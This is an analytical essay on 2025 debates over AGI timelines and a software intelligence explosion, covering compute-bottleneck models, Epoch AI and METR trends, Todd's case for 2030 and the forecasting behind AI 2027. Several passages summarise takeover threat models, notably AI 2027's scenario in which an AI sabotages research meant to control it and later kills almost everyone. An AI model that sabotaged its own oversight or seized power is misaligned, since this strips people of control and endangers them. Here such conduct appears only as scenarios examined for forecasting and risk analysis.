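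Epoch AI had estimated *r* for several kinds of software. Its central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, and its estimates for other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raised their overall estimate to between 1 and 4, because measures of efficiency miss new abilities and many improvements made after a model's initial training. They guessed the size of this adjustment. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power and might have made less progress without it.

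That range includes values on both sides of 1, so the evidence could not show whether the loop would accelerate. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance at roughly even. If it did accelerate, learning efficiency might have a lot of room to improve. They estimated that if a model trained with 10^29 operations were only as capable as a person, it would have learned 100,000 times less efficiently than a human brain does.

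Training might also slow the loop, because a new model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson replied that better algorithms shorten training. A 30-fold gain in efficiency could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for building a more capable model. They expected training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent one.

### Would a shortage of computing stop it?

Epoch AI raised the strongest objection to a software-only explosion, the shortage of computing for experiments that had also worried Aschenbrenner. Economists have a formula that makes the worry precise:

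speed of progress = [½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*K* is computing, *L* is the thinking done by researchers, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is negative, neither can fully replace the other, so with *K* fixed at 1, even unlimited thinking cannot raise the speed above 2^(−1/ρ) times its present level.

| ρ | Fastest possible progress with today's computing |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times the present speed |
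| −0.4 | about 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | no limit |

Epoch AI acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research. It instead used a figure from American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4, and concluded that a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Davidson replied in April in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). His best argument was that researchers need experiments rather than computing power itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability, so the supply of experiments can grow even if the supply of chips doesn't. Over the previous decade, the largest training runs had also grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer experiments near that size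 could be run, yet algorithms kept improving. This counts against the objection that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter.

Davidson also doubted that estimates from manufacturing applied to AI research. Economists estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labor to equipment changes by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. Their data also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. He thought ρ for AI research was probably between −0.2 and 0, because he found a limit below 30 times the present speed hard to believe. This last step was the weakest, since it relied on his own sense of what abundant researchers could do and on conversations with people in the field.

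He gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that AI software would improve at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse gave even odds to the accelerating loop, but that loop could occur without so large an improvement, so the estimates do not conflict. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden later gave about a 60 percent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

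Others reached less favorable results with similar methods. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates that accounting for the role of computing cuts the returns to research to about a third, below the level at which progress accelerates. It proposes testing this directly, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets. In March, both sides were borrowing numbers from other industries or relying on intuition. Data from the AI companies came only in July, when Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assembled figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far thinking can replace computing.

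The outcome of this dispute matters less for MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument than for Eth and Davidson's, because the conservative scenario in "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" has no feedback loop and lets the supply of chips keep growing.

### Slow adoption

In a second objection from Epoch AI, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that AI would create most of its economic value by doing ordinary jobs. According to a response, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, part of their evidence was that research and development had contributed only about 20 percent of past growth in labor productivity. On this view, the world would change as millions of organizations adopted AI, and people would have some warning.

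In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion," MacAskill and Moorhouse allowed for a lag of a few years between research effort and new technology, which would delay the decade of rapid progress but not prevent it. Because inventions take time to spread, they did not claim that average incomes would double within the decade.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expected physical production to follow, with robots building more robots. A robot that worked almost around the clock could replace about five workers earning $50,000 each. If it cost $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run, it would pay for itself in less than six months. This calculation assumes a robot that can do the job, and the paper compares the dexterity of current general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person.

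Slow adoption of AI would postpone many of the predicted benefits, such as higher incomes, but it would offer less protection against the dangers. A new weapon or surveillance system can change the balance of power as soon as one government uses it, even if most businesses have barely started to use AI.

### What the world should prepare for

To show why speed matters, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagined the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. In this scenario, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Technology might speed up tenfold, but people would still think at the same speed and legislatures would still meet on the same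 schedule.

They called the most important decisions of such a period "grand challenges" and defined them by their stakes. How people handle a grand challenge changes the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. The list is broad:

- AI systems might take control from people.
- New weapons might become cheap and hard to defend against. One insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a single large aircraft hangar.
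- A leader might use an automated army and civil service to seize or keep power, as Finnveden had warned.
- A regime might use surveillance and permanently loyal AI to fix its values in place for centuries.
- Some AI systems might be conscious, and nobody has agreed what rights they should have.
- The first country or company to exploit resources in space might gain a permanent advantage.
- Competition might reward whoever takes the most risks.
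- AI might manipulate public debate, although it could also improve it by checking facts and making forecasts.
- The new wealth might reach everyone or only a few.

They added a final category for problems that nobody had yet imagined.

Many people who expect superintelligence think only the first item needs attention now. They reason that if AI escapes control, the others no longer matter, and if it doesn't, people can ask it to solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accepted this argument for some problems, such as drug discovery, but gave three reasons why it fails for others.

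Some challenges arrive before AI can help with them. For example, a small group might use moderately advanced AI to seize a country or an AI company, and any superintelligence built afterward would work for that group.

In other cases the chance to act comes early and then passes. Governments are setting rules for autonomous weapons now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant space agreement had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Negotiating treaties and training officials takes years, and superintelligence might not shorten either by much.

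Finally, people may agree to share power only while nobody knows who will win it. A country with a 20 percent chance of controlling everything should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent share if each additional gain matters less to it than the last. For example, if the value of a share is its square root, the guarantee is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Dafoe had used the same reasoning in 2018 when he suggested agreeing early to share the wealth from AI. But the winner would have the strongest reason to break the agreement just when it came due. MacAskill and Moorhouse admitted that making such promises credible would be "very challenging" and hoped that AI could help enforce them.

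The practical proposals in "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" included spreading data centers and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, letting civil servants use the best AI models, and requiring broad international consent for missions beyond the solar system. The paper recommended that developers decide in advance what an AI system should do if a president gave it an order that might violate the constitution. It also suggested agreeing on a clear signal that an intelligence explosion had begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. It listed mandatory testing before release, a central part of frontier AI regulation in 2023, as one way to slow the explosion.

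"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" also suggested slowing the intelligence explosion by starting it sooner, so that less room for rapid software improvement would remain later. This would smooth out the change but use up some of the time for the preparations the paper recommended.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that much of this preparation would have few downsides if no intelligence explosion came. That is true of research and of training for officials, but slowing AI would also delay its benefits, so the case for slowing it depends more on how likely and how near an explosion is.

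### Where the premises came from

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" opens by saying there is "a serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within ten years. It cites the forecasting website Metaculus, where the community's median date for the first general AI system was mid-2030 as of February 5, 2025. For that forecast, a general AI system is one that passes tests such as a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person. A system could pass without being far smarter than people, so the opening claim also depends on the paper's later argument about rapid improvement.

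| Premise | Source given | Does it come from an AI developer? |
|---|---|---|
| General AI by about mid-2030 | Metaculus | No |
| Training compute grows 4.5× a year | Epoch AI | No, but partly estimated from what companies disclose |
| Training algorithms improve 3× a year | Epoch AI | No |
| Computing to run models grows 2.5× a year | Epoch AI's figures on Nvidia chips, checked against AI companies' revenue | Partly |
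| Running costs fall 10× a year | Published prices and test scores | Partly |
| Improvements after initial training add 3× a year | Anthropic | Yes |
| Task length doubles every seven months | METR | No |
| o3 solves over 70% of SWE-bench Verified | An OpenAI livestream | Yes |
| AI beats all but about 200 active users on Codeforces | OpenAI | Yes |
| Human research effort grows 4% a year; λ and β | Bloom and colleagues | No |

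The threefold gain from improvements after initial training, which comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), has the weakest support. The policy's footnote, reproduced in the forum post *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, gives published references for the growth of computing and algorithms but only an "informal estimate" for this figure. MacAskill and Moorhouse left it out of their 25-fold growth rate but used it to suggest that the true rate might be 75-fold or more. They also relied on it when they wrote that another leap like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would take just over four years. Without it, the leap would take a little over five.

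Removing OpenAI's two coding results would weaken the argument more, because they were part of the evidence that AI was approaching parity. METR's measurements and the GPQA scores collected by Epoch AI would remain. No step of the argument depends on an executive's prediction. The conclusion mentions Amodei only for his phrase about a country of geniuses. A footnote lists Amodei, Altman and Hassabis as signers of a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

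Without the developers' claims, the reasoning about what would follow parity is unaffected, and the evidence that parity is near is weaker but still substantial. The outside figures also have weaknesses. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for the growth of training compute from 2022 to 2024 was 1.5 to 11.8 times a year, and most of the data on the largest recent models were informal estimates. The same evidence also allowed much later dates. Erdil (2025) worked at Epoch AI and had helped produce some of the research on algorithms that MacAskill and Moorhouse cited, yet in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* he expected the full automation of remote work to take about 20 years.

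## January to July 2025: the reasons other researchers gave for turning to AGI

MacAskill and Moorhouse made their case without relying on any executive's prediction. Most other researchers who wrote about AGI in the first half of 2025 did the same, although several quoted such predictions. Some made arguments that didn't depend on when AGI would arrive. Those who argued for a date relied mainly on the growth of computing and METR's measurements of the tasks AI could complete.

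In January, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, published a plan for what to do if AGI arrives by 2027. Later that month, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) described how people might lose power to AI without any sudden breakthrough. That spring, *The case for AGI by 2030* (Todd, 2025) collected the evidence for an early date, and *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025) told a detailed story of AGI arriving early. By July, *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) had cited the executives' predictions as evidence of what the companies meant to do.

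| Work | Date in 2025 | Grounds for expecting AGI soon | Part played by executives' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn's plan | January | Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts; a 10% chance is enough | Not needed |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | January | None needed | Not needed |
| *The case for AGI by 2030* | Spring | Growth in computing and algorithms, test scores, task lengths | Opening illustration |
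| *AI 2027* | April | Kokotajlo's judgment, later supported by METR's data | Opening illustration |
| *Against racing to AGI* | July | Mostly assumed for the sake of argument | Evidence of intentions |

### Arguments that needed no date

Kulveit and colleagues began with the reasons institutions serve people. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and fight wars, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over the work, these institutions depend less on people and have less reason to look after them. This can happen without any AI rebelling, because each organization that hands work to AI gains an advantage over those that hold back, and the others follow. The conference version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), contrasts this process with the abrupt takeovers that safety researchers usually discuss.

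The argument requires only steady improvement, so it holds whether AGI takes five years or thirty. It therefore cannot explain why anyone took up the subject in January 2025 rather than 2020, and a reader could accept every step and still decide to work on something else first.

Two papers on national security also relied little on when AGI would arrive. In February Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND listed five problems that AGI would create for the United States, including new "wonder weapons" and instability while countries compete to build it. They considered AGI plausible and its date very uncertain. In March Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed that rival states deter one another from seizing a decisive lead in AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Wang ran Scale AI, which sold training data to AI companies,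 so not all of these writers were outsiders. Researchers at Forethought also studied AI-enabled coups in this period, developing Finnveden's worry about AI systems that obey any order.

Hobbhahn thought that AI able to replace a top researcher at a leading AI company might plausibly exist by 2027. He argued that even people who expected it later should give this a more than 10 percent chance, which was enough to require a plan. He imagined a company telling him that it expected AGI by 2027 and would follow his advice, as long as this delayed it by no more than three months. He admitted that his own plan was not good enough. He wanted the companies to publish their plans in detail, leaving out any secrets, so that governments, academics and the public could criticize them. Readers replied that his plan gave governments too little to do.

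### Todd's case for 2030

Todd is a founder of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. He opened his essay by quoting Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, each of whom sounded more confident in January 2025 than he had a few months before, and asked whether this was hype. He concluded that they were probably too optimistic but were reacting to real progress, because reinforcement learning had begun to teach models to reason. He wrote that Altman's change of view coincided exactly with o3 in December 2024. The timing was less exact than that, because Altman had already sounded sure in November that he knew how to reach AGI, although OpenAI may have had early results from o3 by then.

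The rest of Todd's argument does not depend on the executives' predictions. He calculated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year and that better algorithms made it three times as effective each year, so effective compute grew twelvefold a year. It had risen about 300,000-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and at the same pace would do so again by about 2028. He expected further gains from training models to reason, letting them think longer and connecting them to tools so that they could work as agents.

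Aschenbrenner had made much the same argument in 2024 but had no good way to get from computing power to the ability to do a job. METR's data on task length helped Todd with this step. GPT-2 could do tasks that take people a few seconds, GPT-4 a few minutes, and the newest reasoning models just under an hour. If task length kept doubling every seven months from one hour in March 2025, it would reach about 86 hours, or two working weeks, by the end of 2028. Todd expected several weeks, because task length had grown faster over the previous year.

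Todd also argued that the years around 2030 would be decisive, because the growth could not continue much longer. Large technology companies could afford a training run costing $10 billion, but one ten times larger would need investment on the scale of the Apollo program. AI chips were on course to use about 4 percent of American electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would take 40 percent. Researchers would run short too. By then, either AI would be good enough to fund and speed up its own development, or progress would slow sharply. He gave each outcome about even odds, but admitted that his estimate moved between 30 and 80 percent depending on the day.

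The slowdown in his second scenario would be severe, though perhaps less severe than he wrote. GPT-4 had followed GPT-3 after about two and a half years. He calculated that another leap of that size would take more than 14 years if computing and algorithms improved by only 50 percent a year. That is correct if 50 percent is their combined improvement, but if each improves by 50 percent, the leap would take about eight years.

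Todd thought the best argument against his view was that much skilled work is poorly defined, depends on a lot of background knowledge and takes months to show results. Reinforcement learning struggles with such work because nobody can quickly check an answer. If coding is half of an engineer's job and AI makes it ten times faster while the rest takes as long as before, the engineer's total output rises by a factor of only 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. His main reply was METR's trend of AI completing longer and longer tasks, since longer tasks usually require more context. But METR's tasks were still much tidier than most jobs.

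Todd's argument did not need the executives' dates, but it used other claims from their companies. He took the $10 billion price of a training run from Amodei, while noting that past trends suggested two or three times as much. He also cited OpenAI's scores for o3 on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. He acknowledged the controversy over OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, but replied that o3 was clearly far better than earlier models. Epoch AI later measured o3 at about 10 percent on FrontierMath, which supports that reply. However, Todd had used OpenAI's figure of 25 percent to project a score of at least 50 percent by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI's result would have given him a much lower starting point.

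In the online discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, one reader questioned the companies' predictions because their revenue projections were far lower than the reader would expect from a company that had AGI. OpenAI reportedly expected $100–120 billion in 2029 and Anthropic $34.5 billion in 2027, while Microsoft was already taking in about $250 billion a year. Someone replied that revenue would keep growing two- to fourfold a year, which gives about those figures, and that widespread automation would not have happened by then. This fits Todd's view that AI might speed up AI research before it took over most ordinary jobs, in which case low revenue would be weak evidence against an approaching intelligence explosion.

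### How *AI 2027* got its date

Kokotajlo and colleagues also began with the executives, noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. In the PDF edition they added that dismissing this as hype would be "a grave mistake". Their scenario follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. By early 2026 its AI makes its progress on algorithms 50 percent faster, and by January 2027 three times as fast. China steals one of its models. Over the following months, automated research produces superintelligence.

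OpenBrain's staff then find signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to slow down. In one ending they keep racing, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the other they slow down briefly and keep control, partly by luck. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, that they had tried to write a happy ending with a much longer slowdown but could not make the international politics believable.

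Kokotajlo and colleagues published a numerical forecast with the story, but Lifland explained that the story's date came before the forecast. He wrote the first draft in early 2024 and set it in 2027 because that was then Kokotajlo's median for AGI. Kokotajlo thought that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks, in which it has to plan and correct its own mistakes. Developers had done little training on such tasks, so he guessed that a few more orders of magnitude of training might be enough. He also could not find a benchmark that AI would fail to master by 2027 if trends continued.

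By the time of publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved later. The team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, and changing the date would have meant a lot of rewriting. According to Lifland, the numerical forecast mostly explained their reasoning. Co-author Scott Alexander subtitled his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But *AI 2027* described its account of 2027 as "roughly our median guess", and the team did not add a note until November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later.

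A date chosen in early 2024 cannot have been a response to o1, o3 or anything the executives said that autumn. But Kokotajlo had worked on OpenAI's governance team until 2024 and had written internal reports about how the race for AGI might unfold, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Like Aschenbrenner, he may have drawn on what he saw there.

He also had a good forecasting record. As he recalled when introducing *AI 2027*, he had written a forecast in 2021 called "What 2026 Looks Like". More than a year before ChatGPT, it predicted that models would reason step by step and that training runs would cost $100 million. Its mistakes included placing American controls on chip exports almost two years later than they came, and predicting a surge of AI propaganda that did not happen. This record is a reason to take his judgment seriously, but people mostly pay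 attention to old forecasts that turned out well.

### Forecasting the superhuman coder

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it for each of its research engineers on 5 percent of its computing power. The AI would only need to write the code for testing other people's ideas. Lifland thought AGI might follow within months or a year.

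Their simpler method extended METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR usually measures the length at which an AI succeeds half the time, but Lifland and Jurkovic required success 80 percent of the time, so their starting point in March 2025 was only 15 minutes. They then guessed the length of task a superhuman coder would have to handle. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half. Lifland's was ten years on tasks like METR's, which he considered equivalent to about six months on a company's real work.

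They assumed that task length was doubling every 4.5 months. This was a compromise between METR's figures of seven months for 2019 to 2025 and three and a half months since 2024. They also gave a 40 to 45 percent chance that the doublings would speed up, with each taking 10 percent less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is then:

- at a constant pace: 4.5 × *n* months
- with shrinking doublings: 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) ÷ 0.1 months

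The table applies these formulas to their guesses, counting 2,000 working hours in a year.

| Length of task required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Date at a constant pace | Date with shrinking doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's median) | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland's median) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's 80% range) | 23.2 | November 2033 | August 2028 |

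These dates don't include the adjustments Lifland and Jurkovic made. They added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracted about one because companies have better models than they release, and allowed for AI speeding up its own development. They ran the calculation many times with different values, and each got a median of 2027.

The assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last matters most. Under it, even infinitely many doublings would take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the AI would be able to do tasks of any length by December 2028. This is why raising the requirement from ten years to 1,200 years adds only four months. If doublings instead stayed at METR's longer-term rate of one every seven months, the AI would meet Jurkovic's requirement in 2031 and Lifland's in 2034.

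Lifland defended the assumption in the AXRP interview, arguing that an AI better than people at everything could finish a task of any length, so the curve must eventually reach infinity. He also thought that going from a 100-year task to a 500-year task takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. These are good reasons to expect acceleration eventually, but they don't show that it had begun by 2025 or that 10 percent was the right amount. METR's recent data also suggested acceleration but covered few models. Lifland said the method's biggest limitations were perhaps the difficulty of setting the curve's shape and wide disagreement about how capable a superhuman coder must be.

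The other method started from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, and the curve reached the level of the best human experts in 2026. They then added time for what the benchmark leaves out, such as working in very large codebases or without tests to show whether the code works. At the 2024 pace of progress, Lifland's median guesses for these gaps add up to about three and a half years and Jurkovic's to a little under three. Guesses from professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch add up to more than six.

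| Median year for a superhuman coder, as of April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending METR's trend | 2027 | 2027 | none |
| RE-Bench plus gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgment | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

All three overall medians were later than the date in the story, and the forecasters from outside the project gave the latest one. Lifland's 80 percent range ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

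A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they keep discovering new gaps after AI has closed the old ones. A reply accepted that this had happened before, as with chess, but argued that earlier benchmarks were more obviously unlike real work. As an illustration of the problem, FutureSearch's forecasters thought AI would take 18 months to learn to work without outside feedback, while Jurkovic thought it would take three months.

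The code also contained an error that exaggerated how much AI would speed up its own development. If AI multiplied the pace of progress by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 at the end, the model should have used 1.87 at the halfway point, but it used 3.06. The error made the median forecast about nine months too early. After another detailed critique, the forecasters conceded that a graph they had posted online did not show a typical run of their model, and that they perhaps should not have used RE-Bench at all.

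By May 2025, feedback had led Lifland to move his results for the two methods to 2029 and 2030. In December, the AI Futures Project's revised model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original had. In the same month, Lifland and Jurkovic added a warning that their forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The original forecast, which used no executive's prediction as an input, showed which assumptions would produce a superhuman coder in 2027, but there was too little evidence to show that those assumptions were likely.

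### What researchers said changed their minds

The arguments researchers published may not be the ones that first persuaded them. One user of an online forum where many of these researchers wrote complained that people who expected AGI within five years often gave no real argument, and instead said that they had thought about it a lot, that it felt intuitive given recent progress, or that people at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to believe it. If the complaint was fair, company opinion had more influence in conversation than in print.

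A year before *AI 2027* appeared, Lifland's median estimate for the arrival of AGI was in the mid-2030s. After METR published its trend and he had worked on the forecast, it was around 2031. He attributed the change to measurements made outside the AI companies and the work of extending them.

In his 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill gave reasons for studying life after AGI beyond the trends that had changed his mind about timing. He had sat in on seminars for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013, found them frustrating, and thought the ideas would have little effect. Their later influence convinced him that early work on a neglected question could matter a great deal. He also thought the subject suited a philosopher. Neither reason depends on when AGI arrives or on what any executive predicted.

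In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with fellow researcher Tsvi, who doubted that AGI was near, Abram Demski gave a franker explanation. He said that his timeline depended heavily on whom he had talked to last. After a conversation with Tsvi, his median estimate put superintelligence decades away, and after one with Kokotajlo, less than ten years away. Two things had recently pushed him toward the earlier dates. The release of o1 persuaded him that AI companies could change their methods when the old ones stopped producing results. *AI 2027* persuaded him that if AI kept improving at the abilities needed for AI research, it could start an intelligence explosion while still lagging at many other things.

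Tsvi asked why success on many tasks should imply success on truly new ones. Demski agreed that models were weak on new tasks. They could explain textbook category theory, a branch of mathematics, but made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in an unfamiliar way. He expected developers to fix such weaknesses one at a time because, unlike safety researchers, they can fail and try again. He based this argument on how research works and did not rely on the executives' predicted dates.

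In 2025, Todd's organization, 80,000 Hours, decided to concentrate on AGI and explained why. It had ranked AI as its most pressing problem since 2016, so the decision changed how much effort it gave to AI more than how important it thought AI was. Its staff wrote that AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years before, and cited the growing resources going into AI and the speed of recent progress. They also thought there was limited time to influence AGI before laws and customs settled. Because Todd helped found the organization, his essay and its decision should not count as independent judgments.

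Such accounts can establish the order of events and what people were willing to say in public, but not what someone would have believed if Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had said nothing. People tend to remember a change of mind as more orderly than it was, and researchers would rather say that a graph persuaded them than a businessman. The accounts are most believable where they embarrass the speaker. Lifland had nothing to gain by revealing that the date came before the forecast, and Demski's admission makes his judgment look less steady. His admission also shows how opinions could spread through a small group. He did not cite an executive, but he did cite Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and OpenAI's o1.

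### Predictions as evidence of intentions

Under the heading "Proponents of AGI Racing", Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quoted AGI predictions from Amodei (2026) and Hassabis (three to five years), along with Altman's statement about knowing how to build AGI. They reported that most of these leaders, and some politicians, wanted their own side to build AGI first. Their introduction cited other sources on the speed of AI progress, including forecasts by Cotra and Davidson and METR's work on task length.

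The race they opposed is a policy of speeding up AI development mainly to reach AGI before a rival, usually the United States before China. Its supporters assume that AGI could come soon, that whoever controls it alone could dominate everyone else, that a country's safety depends on who controls it, and that the rival is racing too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expressed this view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. The first number in each cell is the payoff to country A.

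| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). Both therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rejected these payoffs. They argued that racing raises the risk of nuclear war and of AI escaping control, which harms the winner too, and that the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. They also doubted that a race had begun, and thought that treaties or careful deterrence could prevent one. For much of the argument they granted that AGI might be near.

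AI company leaders' predictions of AGI are much better evidence of what they intend to build than of when it will arrive. An executive might predict early AGI whether or not it was coming, but one who did not intend to build it would have little reason to announce a plan for it, and the companies were spending billions of dollars on the attempt. Even as evidence of intentions, their statements should be discounted somewhat, because talk of a race could also serve a company's ordinary business interests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted that OpenAI had invoked the race with China to argue against restrictions on its use of copyrighted material.

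Governments were using the same language. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and in July 2025 the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan. A researcher who thought AGI was decades away could still worry about what companies and governments would do because they believed it was close.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill asked listeners to reflect that many companies now said they wanted to build AI as good as humans, yet nobody had described a good society in which people lived alongside trillions of such systems. Listeners could share this concern as long as they believed the companies were serious about trying.

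## 2022 to mid-2025: forecasts from outside the companies, and how independent they were

Researchers who argued in 2025 that AGI might be near relied mostly on forecasts and measurements from outside the AI companies. Several of these forecasts had already shifted to much earlier dates before OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, so the reasoning models and the executives' later statements cannot explain the whole shift. But the outside evidence was less independent than it looked, because forecasters watched the companies and one another.

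### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the answers of 2,778 people in autumn 2023 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and defined it as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

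The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2047, compared with 2060 when the same question was asked a year earlier. In the six years before that, the date had moved by only one year, from 2061.

About half the respondents named the years by which they expected a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance. The rest gave the probability for fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The wording made a large difference, with the 50 percent point 17 years away for people who named years and 34 years away for people who gave probabilities. Even 34 years was shorter than the 37 years in the combined forecast of 2022.

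The forecast date for the full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116 between the two surveys. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people should be close to doing every occupation, yet the forecasts for the two were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. Only 15 percent of the people they contacted took part, so a single date from the survey is weak evidence. The change between surveys is better evidence, since any bias from the wording probably affected both. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion.

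AI researchers had also tended to expect progress too late. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts that Todd published in March 2025 and later updated, the 2022 respondents did not expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027. The 2023 respondents said 2025, though AI could arguably already do it when they were surveyed.

AI researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner, but their views on whether an intelligence explosion would follow hardly changed. Grace and colleagues asked them how likely it was that the following argument was broadly correct: if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was "about even" in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

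The 2023 respondents also gave a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. Hobbhahn later argued that a chance of roughly this size was enough to require a plan, so he could have based his case on this survey without mentioning any executives.

### Forecasters with track records

AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting. Superforecasters do, but they know less about the technology. In a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, 33 superforecasters gave a median 25 percent chance of AGI by about 2047. They made this forecast before ChatGPT was released, and some of their predictions about the growth of training compute had proved wrong by the time Todd wrote.

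Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong results in competitions, expected AGI much sooner. Eight members estimated when AI would pass as human in a demanding Turing test against a person who ranked in the top 5 percent and could consult experts. In Epoch AI's summary of their answers from early 2023, the median was 2043, with a 28 percent chance by 2030. These dates were much earlier than the team's estimates from September 2022. Epoch AI attributed much of the change to a shift from using historical base rates toward reasoning about how current AI was improving.

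Metaculus has the most frequently updated estimate. Its question about AGI sets four conditions, including general robotic ability. Todd considered the definition too strict, because a system that could do any job on a computer would fail if it could not control a robot. He also considered it too loose, since a system could pass without being able to carry out long projects or have original scientific ideas. The median forecast was about 2070 in 2020, 2039 in October 2022 and mid-2030 in February 2025.

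The superforecasters used the same definition of AGI as Metaculus. In October 2022, also before ChatGPT, Metaculus users gave a 29 percent chance of AGI by 2030, while the superforecasters gave a 25 percent chance by about 2047. Because the definition was the same, the gap of almost two decades came mainly from who was answering. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and those who choose one about AGI are probably unusually interested in AI. That may make them better informed or more credulous, and it is impossible to tell which from the forecasts alone.

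Todd compared five groups by the year in which each expected a 25 percent chance of AGI.

| Group | Date of forecast | 25% chance by | What they were forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | 2026 | No clear definition |
| Metaculus users | January 2025 | 2027 | Four conditions, including robotics |
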